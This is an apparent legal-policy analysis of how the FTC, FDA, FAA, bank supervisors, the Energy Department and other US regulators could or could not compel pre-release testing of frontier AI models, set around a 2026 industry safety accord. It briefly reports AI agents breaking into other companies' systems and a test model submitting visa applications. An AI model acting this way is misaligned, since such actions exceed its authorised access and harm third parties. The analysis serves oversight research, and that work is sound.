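On September 29 Trump and a group of technology executives signed an accord at the White House. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its main commitments. Each company is to

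- put "robust internal controls" in place;
- work with an "independent external auditor", who assesses whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

The companies also promised to work to ensure that their systems don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently admitted that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

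None of these commitments involves a government test. The auditor works with the company and reports to its board. An audit of controls also differs from a test of the model, because an auditor might confirm that a company has a sound procedure for checking whether a model can write malware, without running the check.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests he didn't think it was legally binding. The text states that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Some of the companies were already doing some of what they promised, and critics objected to the vague wording. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith.

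The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. A company that keeps its promises will produce regular audit reports on its safety controls, and an agency with the power to demand documents could ask for them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

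The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force agreed to commission a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. According to the White House, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

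Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Finance has a similar body, which writes rules for stockbrokers and fines those who break them. Its power comes from federal securities law, which makes most brokers join. No federal law makes AI developers join such an organisation, so a developer that disliked its testing rules could stay out or leave.

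The Force has used firmer language than its legal position supports. On October 9 it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Later, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards).

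Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. They can't replace testing before release, although a bad enough report might prompt officials to ask for a test. Any requirement on companies must also be authorized by law. A task force that the President creates by announcement has no power over private companies beyond what its members' own agencies hold by statute. Clayton's intelligence office has no regulatory authority over software companies, but Ferguson's agency can compel a company to hand over information under a power Congress gave it in 1914.

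## The Federal Trade Commission's investigative powers

The FTC enforces consumer protection and antitrust law across most of the economy, so it can investigate an AI developer without a new AI statute. It has broad powers to obtain information a company already has about its products, but a much weaker claim to the power to order testing, which would require the company to produce new information.

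### Special reports under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) lets the Commission order a company to file "reports or answers in writing to specific questions" about its business, conduct, practices and management. The Commission chooses the form of the report, sets a reasonable deadline and can require answers under oath. It needs no defence purpose, unlike an agency using the Defense Production Act, and it doesn't have to suspect the company of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a case about reports from salt producers, the Supreme Court compared the power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

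In September 2025 the FTC used section 6(b) to study chatbots that act as companions. It sent orders to Google, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Probes AI Chatbots' Impact on Child Safety*. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cited media reports that some firms had released companions without adequately evaluating possible harm to children. The Commission defined a companion as a program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by giving professional advice. That definition seems to cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

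Much of the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* concerns testing. Each company had to describe, with supporting documents:

- how it trained, tested, audited and red-teamed each product before deployment (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses);
- every safeguard it considered or tested before deployment, and why it rejected the ones it left out;
- its standards for deployment, with the main metrics and thresholds it used to judge each version;
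- the job title and expertise of whoever approved the release.

The FTC also asked about products still in development and requested documents about concerns employees had raised. The companies had 45 days to answer. Most of these questions would work well for a frontier model if they were about cyberattacks or biological weapons instead of harm to children, and section 6(b) does not limit the FTC to child safety.

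The Commission's chatbot orders demanded thorough information, but they didn't require any company to run a test. They asked only for information in each company's "possession, custody, or control", and a company that couldn't answer a question fully was to give what it had and explain the gap. In its press release, the FTC said it wanted to learn what steps, "if any", the companies had taken to evaluate their chatbots' safety, allowing for the possibility that some had taken none.

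### Whether a report can include a test nobody has run

The FTC could try to go further by arguing that a model's score on a hacking test is information about the developer's business and so falls under Section 6(b), which covers "such information as it may require".

The best support for this argument is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978). In August 1975 the FTC had ordered about 450 large manufacturers to report their revenues, costs, profits and assets for each line of business, using market categories the Commission had drawn up. Many of the companies didn't keep their books that way, and 180 asked the Commission to withdraw the orders. The court upheld the orders, so the FTC can make a company work out figures it has never compiled.

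But the FTC let companies give estimates where they lacked the underlying data, and told them they didn't need to develop new accounting systems. The D.C. Circuit relied on both points when it rejected the companies' claim that the FTC was making a rule without following the required procedure. The trial judge, in *In Re FTC Corporate Patterns Report Litigation* (1977), accepted that the FTC would have been making a rule if it had prescribed accounting methods. An order to run a specified evaluation on a model looks more like prescribing a method than like asking for last year's profits in a new format.

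No court appears to have settled the matter. The trial judge wrote that "some limit may exist" to section 6(b) but didn't have to find it. He also noted that a court had commented in 1960 on whether the power reaches material a company doesn't keep in the regular course of business, and that neither higher court that heard the case endorsed the comment. The answer may depend on how much new work the testing requires. If a developer already has a finished model and an automated set of tests, running the tests on the model is close to compiling a figure. Designing a new biological weapons evaluation, with outside experts and weeks of work, is much further from anything the 1978 decision allowed.

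Cost would probably not be a good defence. Apart from the Fourth Amendment, courts enforce an order if it is within the agency's power, reasonably relevant, and neither too vague nor too burdensome. The D.C. Circuit said that a company objecting to the burden must show that complying would threaten its normal operations, and it accepted a finding that the manufacturers' costs were trivial compared with their budgets. A frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on computing would struggle to show that one more evaluation threatened its operations.

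Delay would help the developer more. The manufacturers held out for about three years after the orders, until the appeal ruling gave them 30 days to comply. The FTC can ask a court to order compliance. The government can also sue for a daily penalty, which starts 30 days after it notifies the company of its failure to comply, as *United States v. St. Regis Paper Company* (1960) explains. Congress set the penalty at $100 a day in 1914, and even after adjustments for inflation, it is too small to worry a company of this size. Neither remedy stops the company from selling its product in the meantime.

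### Civil investigative demands

When the FTC suspects a violation of consumer protection law, it uses a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Section 20 of the FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. 57b-1, lets the agency require documents, "tangible things", written reports or answers, and oral testimony. Testimony is useful because an engineer may know about a worrying result that nobody wrote down.

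The demand must identify the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. Section 20 defines an investigation as an inquiry into whether someone "is or has been engaged" in an unfair or deceptive practice. For antitrust cases, the U.S. Code also covers preparations for a merger that might break the law once completed. Congress wrote nothing similar for consumer protection, which suggests that a planned release is a poor basis for a demand. This may not protect frontier developers much, because the FTC can investigate the earlier models they already sell and their public statements about those models.

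Written answers under section 20 have the same problem as special reports. The company must swear that it has submitted all the information in its "possession, custody, control, or knowledge", which doesn't include a result that doesn't exist yet.

The FTC's power to demand "tangible things" is more promising. Congress added the phrase to section 20 in 1994 without defining it. The FTC can presumably use it to obtain a toaster and have a laboratory test it. If a model counted as a tangible thing, the FTC could demand a copy and test that, which would make the demand close to an access order.

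A tangible thing is ordinarily something you can touch, though, and a model's weights are a large file of numbers. The FTC could ask for the hard drive that holds them, but a judge might well reject that as a workaround. The FTC would probably have a stronger argument that the weights are documentary material, since it already includes electronic data in its definition of a document. The developer would reply that the examples in section 20, such as books, memoranda and charts, are all things that people read.

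Even if the FTC won on this point, it would receive only a file, because section 20 doesn't require a company to run the model for investigators or to prepare a version with reduced safeguards. To test the model, the FTC would need its own powerful computers and skilled testers. CAISI has testers, but the exceptions to the FTC's confidentiality rule in section 6(f) are for law enforcement agencies, and CAISI isn't one, so the FTC might need the developer's consent to share the model with it.

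A developer also has up to 20 days to ask the Commission to change or withdraw the demand, and doesn't have to comply with the disputed parts while the Commission decides. If the developer still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. Only someone who disobeys the court's final order risks punishment for contempt.

### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

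On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The announcement followed the companies' disclosures about break-ins by their AI agents. The inquiry also covers METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026).

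Two weeks later, on October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing an unnamed source, Curi's *Scoop* (2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and seeks marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. It also reports that the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. A spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

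Some of the incidents involved unreleased models, so the FTC may well obtain records about a model before the public can use it. Section 20 also applies to "any person" who may have relevant information, so the Commission can seek a developer's test results from an outside evaluator. One risk is that evaluators would start to write less down. None of the requests Curi describes would require a company to run a new test or to let the government use a model.

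### Whether an unreleased model can be an unfair practice

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Since 1994, section 5(n) has allowed the FTC to declare a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

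The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone is hurt. But a model that sits unused on its developer's computers is unlikely to injure anyone, even if it might be very dangerous if others had it.

The unfairness argument is stronger when the developer is running the model internally. If a company repeatedly ran an unreleased model on a poorly isolated network, and the model broke into websites, people whose data those sites held could suffer an injury they couldn't avoid. The unfair practice would be running the model carelessly. On that theory, the FTC could demand better containment, but the company wouldn't necessarily have to let the government test the model before selling it.

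Section 13(b) of the Act also lets the FTC ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. A preliminary injunction against an imminent launch would be a release hold, although a judge would impose it. The FTC would have to show that it was likely to win the case and that the injunction was in the public interest. It would need evidence that the model was likely to do substantial harm, which it may lack because the developer refused to allow testing. The developer would also point to the model's benefits, which could be very large for a general-purpose product.

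### What a company says about its own safety

The FTC has an easier case if a developer has made a false claim. Under its long-standing approach to advertising, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. Developers publish a good deal about how they test their models. If a company told customers that it checked whether each model could help with weapons and then skipped the check, the FTC could allege deception without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

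In 2024 the FTC brought a case of this kind against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence.

The settlement allowed DoNotPay to drop the claim instead of running the test. A frontier developer would have the same choice, and the FTC would find it harder to pursue a developer that said nothing about safety. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, which may be difficult if it appeared in a technical document that few customers read.

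This law could still give some force to voluntary promises. A company that advertised its compliance with the September accord but didn't comply could face a deception case. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises this way for decades. States can use similar laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety, Curi reported.

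### Consent orders that require testing

The FTC comes closest to ordering model testing when it settles a case. In a consent order, a company accused of a violation agrees to conditions and faces civil penalties if it breaks them.

The drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed to such an order in December 2023. It had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC said that employees had followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers, and that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy before putting it in stores. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If Rite Aid uses a similar biometric system after that, it must test the system before deployment and regularly afterwards.

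The Rite Aid settlement requires testing before release, but only for one company and one type of product. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had already harmed people, and Rite Aid agreed to the terms. Neither condition is met when a developer has only refused a request from CAISI. The process was also slow, with the settlement coming three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020.

A developer that refused to settle could make the FTC prove its case and then challenge the resulting order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order wasn't specific enough about what the company had to do. An order to test a model "adequately" would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to name the tests, which go out of date quickly.

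The Commission can also cancel its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that burdened AI innovation. Still, a settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic is probably the most realistic way for the current investigation to produce compulsory testing.

### Why a rule would take years

The FTC could try to cover every developer by making a rule under section 18 of the Act, 15 U.S.C. 57a. Such a rule must define particular unfair or deceptive practices, and it may include requirements meant to prevent them. The FTC could argue that releasing a frontier model without specified tests is an unfair practice and that requiring the tests would prevent it. This rule would require all developers to test their frontier models and would, in effect, bar release until they had done so.

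In 1975, Congress deliberately made it difficult for the FTC to issue rules about unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC must publish an advance notice and then a proposed rule. It must have reason to believe that the practice it wants to regulate is widespread, which is hard to show in an industry with a handful of leading companies. It must also offer an informal hearing, where interested parties may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. A court can then set the rule aside if the record lacks substantial evidence for it. The FTC can't avoid these steps by using its general rulemaking power in section 6(g), because Congress excluded such rules from that power.

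The FTC took a little over two years, from December 2021 to February 2024, to issue a fairly uncontroversial rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. It took five years to issue a more contested rule that would have made subscriptions easier to cancel. A federal appeals court struck that rule down in July 2025, before its main provisions took effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The AI industry would have good reason to fight a testing rule at least as hard, and could also argue that Congress never clearly gave a consumer protection agency control over the release of AI models.

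### The developer that refuses CAISI

Suppose the developer that turned CAISI away plans to launch its model in 30 days. The FTC could immediately order a special report, or send a civil investigative demand if it suspected a violation. It would be entitled to the company's existing evaluations, its release standards and its staff's written warnings. At the pace of the chatbot orders, the company's answers would arrive about two weeks after the launch, or later if it objected.

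If the documents showed that the company knew of a serious danger or had lied about its testing, the FTC could sue and might get a testing requirement in a settlement. If the company had run no tests and made no claims, the FTC would receive a sworn statement that the company had no results to hand over. The FTC could use that statement in a later case, but it would learn nothing more about what the model could do.

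## Regulators of particular products and industries

The FTC can obtain a developer's existing records but would struggle to make the developer create new ones. Some specialist regulators can require new tests, because Congress has banned the sale of certain products until the maker proves that they are safe. These laws apply to particular products and businesses, such as medical devices and aircraft, so a general-purpose model usually falls outside them until someone builds it into a regulated product.

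### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the strongest power over unreleased products of any regulator an AI company is likely to deal with. That power covers medical devices, which 21 U.S.C. § 321(h) defines to include instruments, machines and similar articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. Software can meet this definition.

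FDA judges a seller's intent mostly from labels, advertising and other statements, though it can also consider a product's design and how the company sells it. Two companies could sell the same model, and only the one that advertised it for detecting cancer would clearly be selling a device. Developers know that many people ask chatbots about their symptoms, and FDA could cite that knowledge as evidence of intent. But a developer that sells a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for a diagnosis has a good argument that it doesn't intend the model for that use.

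The proof FDA requires for a medical device depends on the device's risk. Companies can sell most low-risk devices without review. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one lawfully on the market. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, and the maker must submit scientific evidence, usually from clinical studies, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If a company sells a device without the clearance or approval it needs, the government can ask a court to stop the sales or seize the product.

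This is a release hold, which FDA can use to decide what the applicant tests. A company that doesn't want to run the tests can withdraw its application and not sell the product. FDA can also issue a true test order, but for devices that have already been through review. Section 360l of title 21 lets it require manufacturers of certain moderate-risk and high-risk devices to study how the devices perform in use.

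In 2016 Congress took some health software out of the device definition, including administrative tools and general wellness apps. It also excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a software function qualifies for this exclusion only if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical equipment.
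- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A model that answers a doctor's written question and cites the relevant studies could meet all four conditions. A model that reads X-rays fails the first, and one that advises patients directly fails the third. The fourth is difficult for language models to meet because the reasons a model gives for an answer may not be what produced it.

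In January 2026, FDA relaxed its policy on software that gives the user one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance treated such software as a device. Now FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for exclusion, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains. FDA could reverse this policy without an act of Congress. It can also bring excluded software back under the device rules if it finds, after notice and comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But this power covers only software with a medical function, so FDA couldn't use it to regulate a general-purpose model for its hacking ability.

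The companies that build medical products on frontier models usually did not train those models. According to FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), models that can serve many purposes, which the agency calls "foundation models", are not generally intended for use as a device. A company that adapts one to diagnose patients may be making a device, and FDA looks to that company for evidence about the device.

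In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The device maker would have to evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The amount of evidence required could depend on how far the software directs or replaces human decisions and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

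Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes two kinds of test that the FDA is considering. Benchmarking would use standard questions and datasets to measure the device's clinical knowledge and safety behaviour. Clinical confirmation would look for problems that benchmarking misses, for example by running the software on real patient records or alongside doctors without letting it affect treatment. Both kinds of test measure how well a device does its medical job, so a model could pass them all and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

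Device makers may also know little about the model they are building on. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists limited visibility into other companies' foundation models among the risks FDA's paper identifies. FDA proposes a master file, in which a model's developer would give the agency information about the model. Device makers could then cite the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. Filing would be voluntary, so a developer that refused CAISI could refuse FDA as well, though it might lose some medical customers to a more open competitor.

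None of these ideas is policy yet, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether they fit the agency's existing legal powers. Lenz thinks the suggestions for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes, but some of the ideas for monitoring after sale may need new authority. FDA also has little experience with such devices. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

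### Aircraft and cars

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the clearest power to order tests. Before a company can sell a new airliner design for ordinary use, it needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. Section 44704 of title 49 requires the FAA to run whatever tests it considers necessary for safety or to make the applicant run them. Engines and propellers need type certificates too.

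The FAA's review covers software that is part of the design. Under the usual method, the manufacturer shows that each piece of safety-critical code carries out a written requirement. A frontier model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so a manufacturer would find it very hard to certify such a model for controlling an engine. The manufacturer would have to persuade the FAA to accept another kind of proof, and the FAA could demand extensive testing before agreeing.

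The FAA can't require testing of a model until somebody applies for a certificate, so the possibility that an aircraft manufacturer might one day use the model isn't enough. If a pilot asks a chatbot to help plan a route, the chatbot doesn't become part of the aircraft's design, and the airline and the pilot remain responsible for the flight.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for cars, and manufacturers certify under section 30115 of title 49 that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA doesn't approve a car before it goes on sale. It buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall if it finds a violation or a safety defect.

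Most of NHTSA's standards concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A carmaker can therefore sell a car with a new AI driving system without first proving to NHTSA that the system drives well. If the car departs from a standard, for example by having no mirrors, the company has to make a safety case to get an exemption. That gives NHTSA some control before release, but only over unusual designs.

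NHTSA has much stronger powers to investigate. Under section 30166 it can inspect vehicles and premises, demand records and make manufacturers file reports. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance systems. It also maintains that software can be "motor vehicle equipment", so it might be able to demand answers directly from a developer that supplied a model to steer cars, but not from one whose model has nothing to do with vehicles.

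### Household products and radio equipment

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers a broader range of products. Section 2052 of title 15 defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component of one, that a company makes or distributes for people to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. A talking toy is plainly an article, and a model inside it could count as a component. A chatbot on a website fits the definition less easily, because "article" ordinarily means a physical thing and the developer could argue that it sells a service.

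In lawsuits over injuries, courts are starting to consider whether AI software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. That ruling concerned state law and doesn't settle what counts as a product under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's statute.

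Even if the CPSC won the argument, it would not gain the power to approve chatbots. It would first have to write a safety standard, and manufacturers would then have to certify, based on tests, that their products met it. An outside laboratory accepted by the CPSC tests children's products. The standard would have to address an unreasonable risk of injury, meaning physical harm or illness, which excludes most of the damage a cyberattack might do. The CPSC must instead rely on a voluntary industry standard if one would adequately reduce the risk and companies would probably follow it.

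Section 2076 lets the CPSC require a manufacturer to sell it a consumer product at cost, which is the only one of its powers that resembles an access order. For a chatbot, though, the Commission would probably get only a cheap subscription to the public version, with the safeguards on.

Companies generally can't market equipment that emits radio signals, such as phones and wireless baby monitors, until it has gone through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorisation process. Many of these products need tests at an accredited laboratory. The FCC's main authority for this, section 302a of title 47, is meant to prevent harmful interference, so the laboratory measures signals and wouldn't examine what an AI assistant on the phone can do.

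The FCC also refuses to authorise equipment from certain companies, including Huawei, on national security grounds. It relies on security findings by Congress or other parts of the government, and its list of restricted products covers communications equipment and services. A developer that sold smart glasses running its AI model would need the FCC's approval for the radio in them, but if it offered the same model through a website, there would be no radio for the FCC to test.

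### Banks and their suppliers

Bank supervisors can sometimes examine a bank's suppliers as well as the bank itself. The main federal supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their power comes from the *Bank Service Company Act* (2014), in section 1867(c) of title 12 of the U.S. Code. When a regularly examined bank has another company perform certain services for it, that work is "subject to regulation and examination" as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must also notify its supervisor of the arrangement.

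The services include "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions" and many other activities the law allows banks to carry out. A model that scores payments for signs of fraud easily qualifies. A chatbot subscription that bank employees use to draft emails is more doubtful, though a bank regulator could call it clerical work.

The supervisor would have a fairly good argument for requiring tests of the fraud service. If the bank had built the model itself, examiners could review how the bank had checked it and tell the bank to fix any weaknesses. Section 1867(c) lets them examine the developer's work to the same extent, and the agencies can issue orders needed to carry out the Act. They might therefore be able to make the developer test whether criminals can fool the model, or make it let examiners test this themselves.

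The Act covers only the developer's performance of the service, not its whole business. Examiners could justify testing for leaks of customer data much more easily than testing for knowledge of dangerous viruses. Hacking ability is a closer case, because if the model could act on the bank's network, a supervisor would have good reason to ask what it might do there.

The power also depends on a bank using the service, which normally happens after release. But if a bank received a model early in a staged release, as a trusted partner under Order 14409, its supervisor could in theory examine the service before the public release. The developer could avoid this by leaving banks out of the first group. A bank might also download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help. The developer would then be performing no service for the bank, so the supervisor could examine only the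 bank.

Supervisors are taking more interest in these suppliers. In November 2025 the OCC asked for comments on small banks' dealings with essential technology companies, including those providing AI services, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). Bank agencies already examine significant service providers, but Covington cautioned that the OCC would have to consider whether its ideas went beyond examining services for banks to regulating technology companies more broadly.

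Many of those who replied wanted more supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026) describes complaints from banks and financial technology firms about companies such as Fiserv, which sells the software that many banks run on. They complained mostly that these suppliers block innovation, so their complaints only weakly support testing frontier models.

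In April 2026 the OCC said that it, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including systems that act on their own (The Daily Record, 2026). The OCC also replaced its guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use, but left out generative and agentic AI because they were "novel and rapidly evolving". Examiners can still question a bank about such a model, but they have less written guidance to hold the bank to.

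*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October the three agencies were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI technology, whether they relied on AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. No supervisor appears to have announced an examination of a frontier developer under the Bank Service Company Act, but agencies keep examination findings confidential, so one could have taken place without public knowledge.

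Banking trade groups have considered whether supervisors should use the Act more. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report on how banks manage their suppliers, they complain that banks may be unable to get test results from large suppliers. A bank has little bargaining power when only a few companies offer what it needs. The groups suggest that banks report uncooperative suppliers to the agencies, which could consider those reports when choosing whom to examine.

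They stopped short of recommending that agencies rely on the Act immediately. Supervisors have too few examiners, and it isn't always clear which suppliers the Act covers. It is also unsettled whether an agency can send a nonbank company the kind of formal criticism it sends to banks. But the trade groups argue that many of these obstacles are a matter of priorities, since only a handful of companies provide the leading models. They also expect suppliers to cooperate more if the agencies make clear that they are willing to use the Act.

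That is plausible, partly because a supervisor can pressure a developer without testing anything. It can tell a bank that using an unexamined model is unsafe, and the bank will probably stop using it. The developer would lose a customer but could still release the model to everyone else.

### Nuclear secrets

The Energy Department's powers concern a kind of information rather than a product. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing the nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. The definition has no exception for information that a private person works out alone. The government has long maintained that such information is secret from the moment it exists.

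In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the government's legal theory.

The same theory could cover a frontier model. If the model could give correct, still-secret instructions for building a nuclear bomb, the government could argue that releasing it would communicate Restricted Data to every user. The government could then ask a court under 42 U.S.C. § 2280 to block the release as an imminent violation.

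To get one, the government would need evidence of what the model can explain, and it may lack that evidence without a test, as with an FTC injunction. It would also have to address the Act's state-of-mind requirement. Communicating Restricted Data is a crime under section 2274 if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that the data will be used that way. A developer that had never tested its model for nuclear knowledge could say that it had no such reason.

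The Energy Department can subpoena witnesses and documents under section 2201, so it could ask for any nuclear evaluations the developer had already done. It has a weaker case for ordering tests, because the Act's inspection powers mainly cover nuclear materials and facilities. The Act's provision for orders to protect Restricted Data applies to data that people receive through activities authorised under the Act, such as work on a government contract. A department lawyer could argue that protecting nuclear secrets requires finding out whether a model contains them, but that would stretch a law about guarding known secrets to cover searches of private software.

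Developers have a practical reason to let the Department of Energy test their models, since their own staff usually lack the classified knowledge to check answers about nuclear bomb design. Anthropic has voluntarily worked on such tests since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile.

### Government networks

CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, can issue "binding operational directives", but they bind only federal agencies. Section 3552 of title 44 defines one as a compulsory direction to an agency to protect federal information and systems. The directives don't cover military and intelligence systems. CISA could use one to keep an untested model off civilian government networks, but it couldn't make the developer test the model or delay selling it to anyone else.

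CISA has narrow powers over private companies. It can issue a subpoena to identify the owner of a vulnerable system connected to critical infrastructure. A 2022 law also requires it to write rules making critical infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents, and lets it subpoena companies that fail to report. A developer might have to report a break-in under such rules, but CISA couldn't use them to test a model before release.

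### One model in four products

Suppose the developer that refused CAISI sells its model to the public as a chatbot and licenses it to three companies. The model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks, and only the developer knows this.

| Product | Who answers to the regulator | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that reads chest scans and suggests a diagnosis | The company that makes the tool | FDA can keep it off the market until the company shows that it works safely |
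| A driving system in a car | The carmaker, and perhaps the developer as an equipment supplier | NHTSA can demand records, test cars already on sale and order a recall |
| A bank's fraud detection service | The bank, and the developer for the work it does for the bank | Supervisors can examine the service and may be able to require tests of it |
| A general chatbot | The developer | None of these regulators has a clear power to require a test before release |

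Each regulator would be looking for something different, so all of them could miss the model's hacking ability. FDA requires cybersecurity evidence for connected devices, but its concern is whether an attacker could break into the scanning tool. NHTSA would want to know why a car crashed. Bank examiners would be most likely to find the problem because they already worry about AI agents and attacks on banks, but even they would start with the risks to one bank.

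Regulators might be testing a substantially different model from the one behind the public chatbot. A medical device maker would probably retrain the model on scans and block unrelated requests. FDA could test the resulting tool and correctly conclude that it was safe, but it would learn very little about the chatbot, which people could ask to do almost anything.

Tests of a product built on a frontier model may come after the model's release. A company needs months or years to build a medical product on a model, test it and apply to FDA, and it will often start with a model that is already on sale. By the time FDA reviews the product, the public may have been using a chatbot based on the same model for a year, and the developer may have replaced that model with a more capable one. Bank supervisors can move faster, but they would also usually start after the bank had signed a contract.

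The developer could bring the chatbot under FDA's rules through its own marketing. If the developer advertised a feature that diagnosed skin cancer from a photograph, FDA could require evidence before that feature was sold. But FDA assesses a product's medical functions separately from its other functions, so the developer could remove the feature, or hold it back until FDA cleared it, and release the rest of the chatbot.

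## Testing as a condition of selling to the government

A federal agency can also ask for tests as a customer. It can write a test into its solicitation (the document that invites companies to bid) or into the contract. A company that objects can decline to bid and lose the sale. If the company signs the contract and then refuses the test, the agency can stop using the model, end the contract and claim damages. But the agency can't fine the company as a regulator might, and an ordinary purchase gives the agency no control over what the company sells to anyone else.

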